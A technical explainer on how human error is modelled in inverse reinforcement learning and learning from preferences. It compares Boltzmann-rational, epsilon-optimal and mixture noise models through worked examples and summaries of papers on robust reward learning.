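With Wikispeedia players, this predicted the target article much more accurately than standard Bayesian IRL. The improvement came from changing the options people are assumed to choose between, while keeping graded errors. This is good evidence that treating single actions as the options is wrong for some tasks, and that doing so can affect inference. But inferring which article someone is looking for is easier than inferring how she weighs time, comfort and safety, and the result does not show whether choices between routines have an error floor.

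For most real behaviour, the true reward function is unknown, so a learner's conclusions can't be checked against it. *LESS is More*, which had people demonstrate tasks to a robot arm, instead measured how much the learner's conclusions changed when it compared the demonstrations with different random samples of possible movements. A learner that always reached the same wrong conclusion would score perfectly on this measure. With a single demonstration and small samples, LESS gave more stable conclusions than the Boltzmann model in a task that involved a laptop. The Boltzmann model was more stable with several demonstrations and the smallest sample.

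## Combining graded errors with a constant error rate

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the penalty for an error grows without limit as the value lost grows, so one large error can outweigh many good choices. The epsilon-optimal model caps the penalty but ignores how much value was lost. Experiments suggest that people make errors less often when they would lose more value, but not that such errors ever disappear. A model of human error may therefore need both an error rate that falls as the potential loss grows and a constant error rate.

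### One bad choice among twenty

The observer sees the same twenty choices as before, fourteen of A, five of B and one of C. It now compares R1, which gives A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0, with a new candidate, R5, which gives them the values 10, 9 and 8. The two reward functions differ only in the value of C.

With β = 1, the nineteen choices of A and B favour R1 by 1.8 nats, or about 6 to 1, because under R5 she would take C 9 per cent of the time, which leaves less probability for A and B. The single choice of C favours R5 by 7.9 nats, so all twenty choices together favour R5 by 6.1 nats, or about 450 to 1. She would have to make about 65 more choices without taking C to bring the odds back to even.

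R5 may be right, since a person who takes an option once in twenty times may well like it. But the observer is this confident only because, under the model, someone with R1 picks C once in 30,000 choices. The problem gets worse as the differences in value grow. If the rival to R5 gave C a value of −90 instead of 0, it would take more than a thousand choices of A and B to offset the evidence from one choice of C.

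An epsilon-optimal observer has the opposite problem. A is best under both R1 and R5, so the observer would still be undecided between them after a million more choices, even if she never took C again.

### The mixture model

A mixture model assumes that the person usually follows the Boltzmann formula but makes a fixed share of her choices, δ, completely at random. If there are n actions,

P(a | s, R) = (1 − δ) × exp(β × Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q*(s, b)) + δ / n

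The random draw includes the best action, as in the epsilon-greedy rule. At δ = 0, the combined model is the Boltzmann-rational model. As β goes to infinity, the combined model becomes the epsilon-greedy rule, which matches the epsilon-optimal model when each state has the same number of actions and one best action.

No action can now have a probability below δ/n. With δ = 5 per cent and three actions, this minimum is one in sixty, so a single choice cannot shift the log odds between two reward functions by more than 4.1 nats. The table shows the evidence that the twenty choices provide about R1 and R5 at different values of δ, with β = 1.

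| δ | Evidence from the As and Bs | Evidence from the C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.79 for R1 | 7.91 for R5 | 6.11 for R5 |
| 1% | 1.78 for R1 | 3.31 for R5 | 1.53 for R5 |
| 5% | 1.73 for R1 | 1.81 for R5 | 0.08 for R5 |
| 10% | 1.67 for R1 | 1.23 for R5 | 0.43 for R1 |

At δ = 5 per cent, R1 and R5 are almost equally likely. R1 predicts a C in 1.7 per cent of choices and R5 in 10.2 per cent, so one C in twenty choices fits both about equally badly. Unlike the epsilon-optimal observer, this one can distinguish between them by observing more choices. Twenty more choices without a C would make the odds about 6 to 1 for R1, while a second C would make them nearly 7 to 1 for R5.

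The mixture also fits a person who makes bad errors as often as mild ones. With a very high β and δ = 45 per cent, it exactly matches the epsilon-optimal person's rates of 70, 15 and 15 per cent, which no value of β can do alone. In the four-action example, fitting only β led the learner to the wrong reward function. Fitting both β and δ leads it to the right one, because only the true reward function can then reproduce the person's choices exactly.

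The random part of the model still doesn't depend on how bad a mistake is. If C means a loss of 1,000, a person with δ = 5 per cent chooses it once in sixty choices. Unlike a single β, the mixture can describe a careful person with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but it can't describe someone who often presses the wrong button on a coffee machine and takes great care near the button that sets off the fire alarm.

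### Telling β and δ apart

An observer who knows the rewards can estimate both parameters, but only from choices with different value gaps. Suppose a woman chooses between two options with a gap of 1 and errs 26.9 per cent of the time. She may have β = 1 and never choose at random, or β = 2 and choose at random 39 per cent of the time. With a gap of 10, she would err about once in 22,000 choices in the first case and about once in five in the second. The observer can therefore estimate δ from errors at very large gaps, where the error rate with two options is δ/2, and then estimate β from errors at small gaps.

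If the rewards are also unknown, choices from a single menu aren't enough to estimate both the rewards and δ. Suppose unlimited data show that the person takes A, B and C exactly 70, 25 and 5 per cent of the time, and set β to 1. If δ = 0, C is 2.6 points worse than A. If δ = 10 per cent, C is 3.7 points worse. If δ = 15 per cent, all her choices of C are random and C may be infinitely bad. The estimate for C therefore depends mostly on the assumed rate of random choice, while the estimated gap between A and B only rises from 1.0 to 1.2 points.

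A second menu without A would help tell the three explanations apart, since they predict that she takes B 83, 89 and 92.5 per cent of the time, respectively.

Even with δ known, the cap on the penalty leaves a mixture observer hardly able to measure large gaps. Under R1 with β = 1 and δ = 5 per cent, the person takes C in 1.670 per cent of choices, compared with 1.667 per cent if C were infinitely bad. Detecting that difference would take tens of millions of choices.

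### Ten per cent random answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is an influential early example of a mixture in reward learning. It describes training simulated robots and Atari players from human judgements. A rater watched two clips of the machine's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. The researchers fitted a reward function to these answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann-rational model for two options, and took the value of each clip to be the sum of its rewards.

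"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) modifies the Boltzmann-rational model by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. The paper's reason is that raters "have a constant probability of making an error", which does not fall to zero however large the difference in reward. With two options, a random answer is wrong half the time, so the model's error rate is always at least 5 per cent.

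Christiano and colleagues give no measurements of this error rate. They write that their changes to the basic method helped in early experiments, but when they later removed parts of the method one at a time, they did not test removing the constant error rate. On most of the Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of answers from a perfect simulated rater, or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated answers. Human error may explain the shortfall, but they also mention inconsistency between raters and the uneven pace of their answers.

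The 10 per cent term greatly reduces the influence of an answer that strongly contradicts the current estimate. Each answer pulls the estimated rewards of the two clips towards agreement with it. Suppose the current estimate puts the first clip 5 points ahead and the rater prefers the second. The pull of this answer is 99 per cent of the maximum in the plain Bradley–Terry model, but about 11 per cent with the 10 per cent term. At a difference of 10 points, the term reduces the pull to almost zero. This protects a good estimate from careless answers, but a program that has become confident of the wrong ranking may treat the answers that would correct it as noise.

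The plain model remains the usual choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of the most common objective for training reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends it because it gives a simple loss, but notes that it does not capture every source of variation in people's preferences.

Researchers have also built a constant error rate into simulated raters, to test whether their methods work despite it. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, draws each answer from a Boltzmann formula and can then flip it with a fixed probability. Flipping a share p of the answers is equivalent to answering a share 2p at random, so Christiano and colleagues' 10 per cent of random answers corresponds to flipping 5 per cent. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses this design, along with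 raters who pay more attention to some moments of a clip than to others, skip some questions and call close pairs equal.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) tests graded and constant errors separately. One simulated rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, and another always knows the better clip but gives the wrong answer 10 or 15 per cent of the time. According to the paper, no reward function can explain the second rater's wrong answers. Suppose clip A is better than B, and B is better than C. With a 10 per cent error rate, the second rater picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those rates imply odds of 81 to 1 (9 × 9) for A over C, or 98.8 per cent, but the rater still picks A only 90 per cent of the time. Comparisons among several options can therefore reveal a constant error rate that choices from a single menu would not.

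Robust statistics offers alternatives that do not require a fixed δ. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) gives every comparison its own correction term and penalizes the corrections in proportion to their size, so that most of them stay at zero. The paper warns that without such a safeguard, a few outliers may make a model fit the good answers badly, as happens when a single C turns the observer towards R5. Under this method, the penalty for a bad error still grows with the gap, but more slowly.

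*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) goes further and fits the reward function only to the share of comparisons that the function explains best. With a share of 95 per cent, this rule would drop the single choice of C from the twenty choices under both R1 and R5, leaving 1.8 nats in favour of R1. The rule removes the worst-fitting choice whether or not it was an error, while the mixture weighs both possibilities. If the person really does like C now and then, the rule would discard the only evidence of it.

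### Sparse noise in demonstrations

*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) applied a similar idea to Bayesian IRL. Its examples are taxi drivers who do not know the roads well and those who take detours to raise the fare. Such trips are rare but may be far from optimal, and a learner that gives all trips equal weight will distort the reward function to fit them.

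Zheng and colleagues' model gives each action its own inverse temperature, between 0 and 1. An action with a value of 1 follows Ramachandran and Amir's formula, while one with a value of 0 is chosen at random and reveals nothing about the rewards. The mixture model is a special case that allows only the values β and 0. Zheng and colleagues use a prior that makes most values close to 1 but allows a few to be close to 0. They build it from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. A Gaussian has thinner tails, so it would not let the inverse temperature of a very bad action fall far enough.

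The algorithm alternates between estimating how reliable each action is, given the current reward function, and using those estimates to sample a new reward function with PolicyWalk. Unreliable actions carry little weight in the sampling. The estimates also show which drivers to be suspicious of.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated grids in which 10 per cent of the routes were nearly random. It recovered the rewards more accurately than either Ramachandran and Amir's method or a version with a Gaussian prior, and it was also better at identifying the nearly random routes. This is expected, since the simulation matched the model's assumption that each route has a single reliability, either high or low.

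Zheng and colleagues then used over 3,000 taxi trips on about 500 road segments in Shenzhen. Most of the training trips carried passengers, but 10 per cent were either empty taxis or obvious detours. On separate trips with passengers, the method typically gave the drivers' actual turns a probability of about 96 per cent, clearly higher than the two other methods did. They conclude that sparse noise is quite common in real driving data. The experiment can't support that, because they set the 10 per cent share themselves. The drivers of the empty taxis were also looking for passengers, so they had a different reward function and weren't making errors.

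The result is still useful for mixed data sets. Ziebart and colleagues discarded odd trips before fitting their model. Reducing the weight of such trips within the model avoids some of the selection that discarding them causes, and allows a trip's weight to change as the reward estimate changes.

### Careful and careless people

A constant error rate in pooled data may come from differences between people. Suppose a careful woman with β = 2 and a careless man with β = 0.2 both have reward function R1 and make equally many choices. Together they take A 69.6 per cent of the time, B 26.9 per cent and C 3.5 per cent. A single person with β = 1 and δ = 10 per cent would take them 69.1, 27.5 and 3.3 per cent of the time. An observer would need a great many choices to tell the pair from the single person, although neither member of the pair ever chooses completely at random. But an observer who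 knows who made each choice would soon notice that the man makes almost all the choices of C.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) present a method called IRLEED in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. It extends maximum causal entropy IRL by giving each person her own inverse temperature and bias. The bias is the difference between the reward function she acts on and the true one, which is assumed to be the same for everyone. When the program updates the shared reward function, it weights each person's feature counts by her inverse temperature, so careful people count for more.

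Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL treats all the demonstrators as one person. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that its policy therefore earns only the demonstrators' average reward. IRLEED can do better than the average, and in some experiments it did better than the best demonstrator.

In small grids, IRLEED learned from five simulated people whose errors followed its own model. Its policies earned 30 per cent more than those of maximum-entropy IRL, on average across 121 combinations of carefulness and bias. The advantage was largest when the people were precise but biased, where no choice of β alone would help. In a simulated moon landing with noisy and biased demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, while IQ-Learn scored 0.68 times as much. When all the demonstrators were good, the methods did about equally well.

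Tests with human data are less conclusive. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined an expert program's play with recordings of skilled human players in two Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, adding the human recordings raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910, while IQ-Learn's stayed at about 755. However, the recordings differed from the simulator in colour and frame rate, so IRLEED may have corrected for those differences rather than for human error.

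The method can't guarantee that it finds the true reward function. It could fit everyone's behaviour with no shared rewards and a separate bias for each person, so it penalises large biases. If everyone has the same bias, more data will not separate that bias from what they want.

### Hard situations and early mistakes

The same person may also be careful in some situations and careless in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s) of the state, so that a path has probability

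P(path) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) × cost(s))

where the sum runs over the states along the path. Both β(s) and the cost are weighted sums of the state's features.

As with a single unknown β, one person's choices aren't enough to separate carefulness from cost. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share the same costs but differ in β(s). This can work when there are few features, because the factor everyone shares must be the cost. It fails if every state has its own free cost and its own β for each person, because doubling everyone's β in one state and halving that state's cost would leave all the choices unchanged.

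A low β(s) in this formula makes passing through state s count for less, so the model predicts that the person enters a heavily penalized state as though the penalty were small. To describe someone who errs more in difficult states, such as a confusing junction, β(s) would have to multiply the differences in Q* between the actions available there. Lerner planned to test the idea on records of 88 people playing *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, but did not run the experiments. The only results are preliminary and come from a simulated grid, where the method recovered the parameters that had generated the data.

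Errors can also become rarer as a person learns. Suppose the woman who took C once in twenty choices did so on her first choice, when she knew nothing about the options and picked at random. She has known their values ever since. Her first choice had a probability of one third under both R1 and R5, so it is no evidence for either, and the other nineteen choices favour R1 by 1.8 nats. If she had taken C on her twentieth choice, the Boltzmann observer would again favour R5 by 6.1 nats. A model with a fixed β or a fixed ε does not account for the order of the choices.

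*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner. One is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer who always guesses that the learner's latest action is best will have a total loss barely higher than the learner's. But the observer is not guaranteed to learn how the learner values the other actions, because a learner who settles on A immediately may like B and C just as much as A or not at all.

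The other learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that approach the true ones. The observer can recover her value gaps from how often she has chosen each action, just as with a Boltzmann-rational person who isn't learning. The average error goes to zero even though her early choices reflect wrong estimates. The guarantee is weak for actions she rarely takes, such as C under R1, because the bound on the error grows as the smallest choice probability shrinks.

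The two noise models therefore still differ when errors decline over time. The paper acknowledges that Boltzmann rationality is a demanding assumption, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action and still choose the wrong one at the rate given by the formula.
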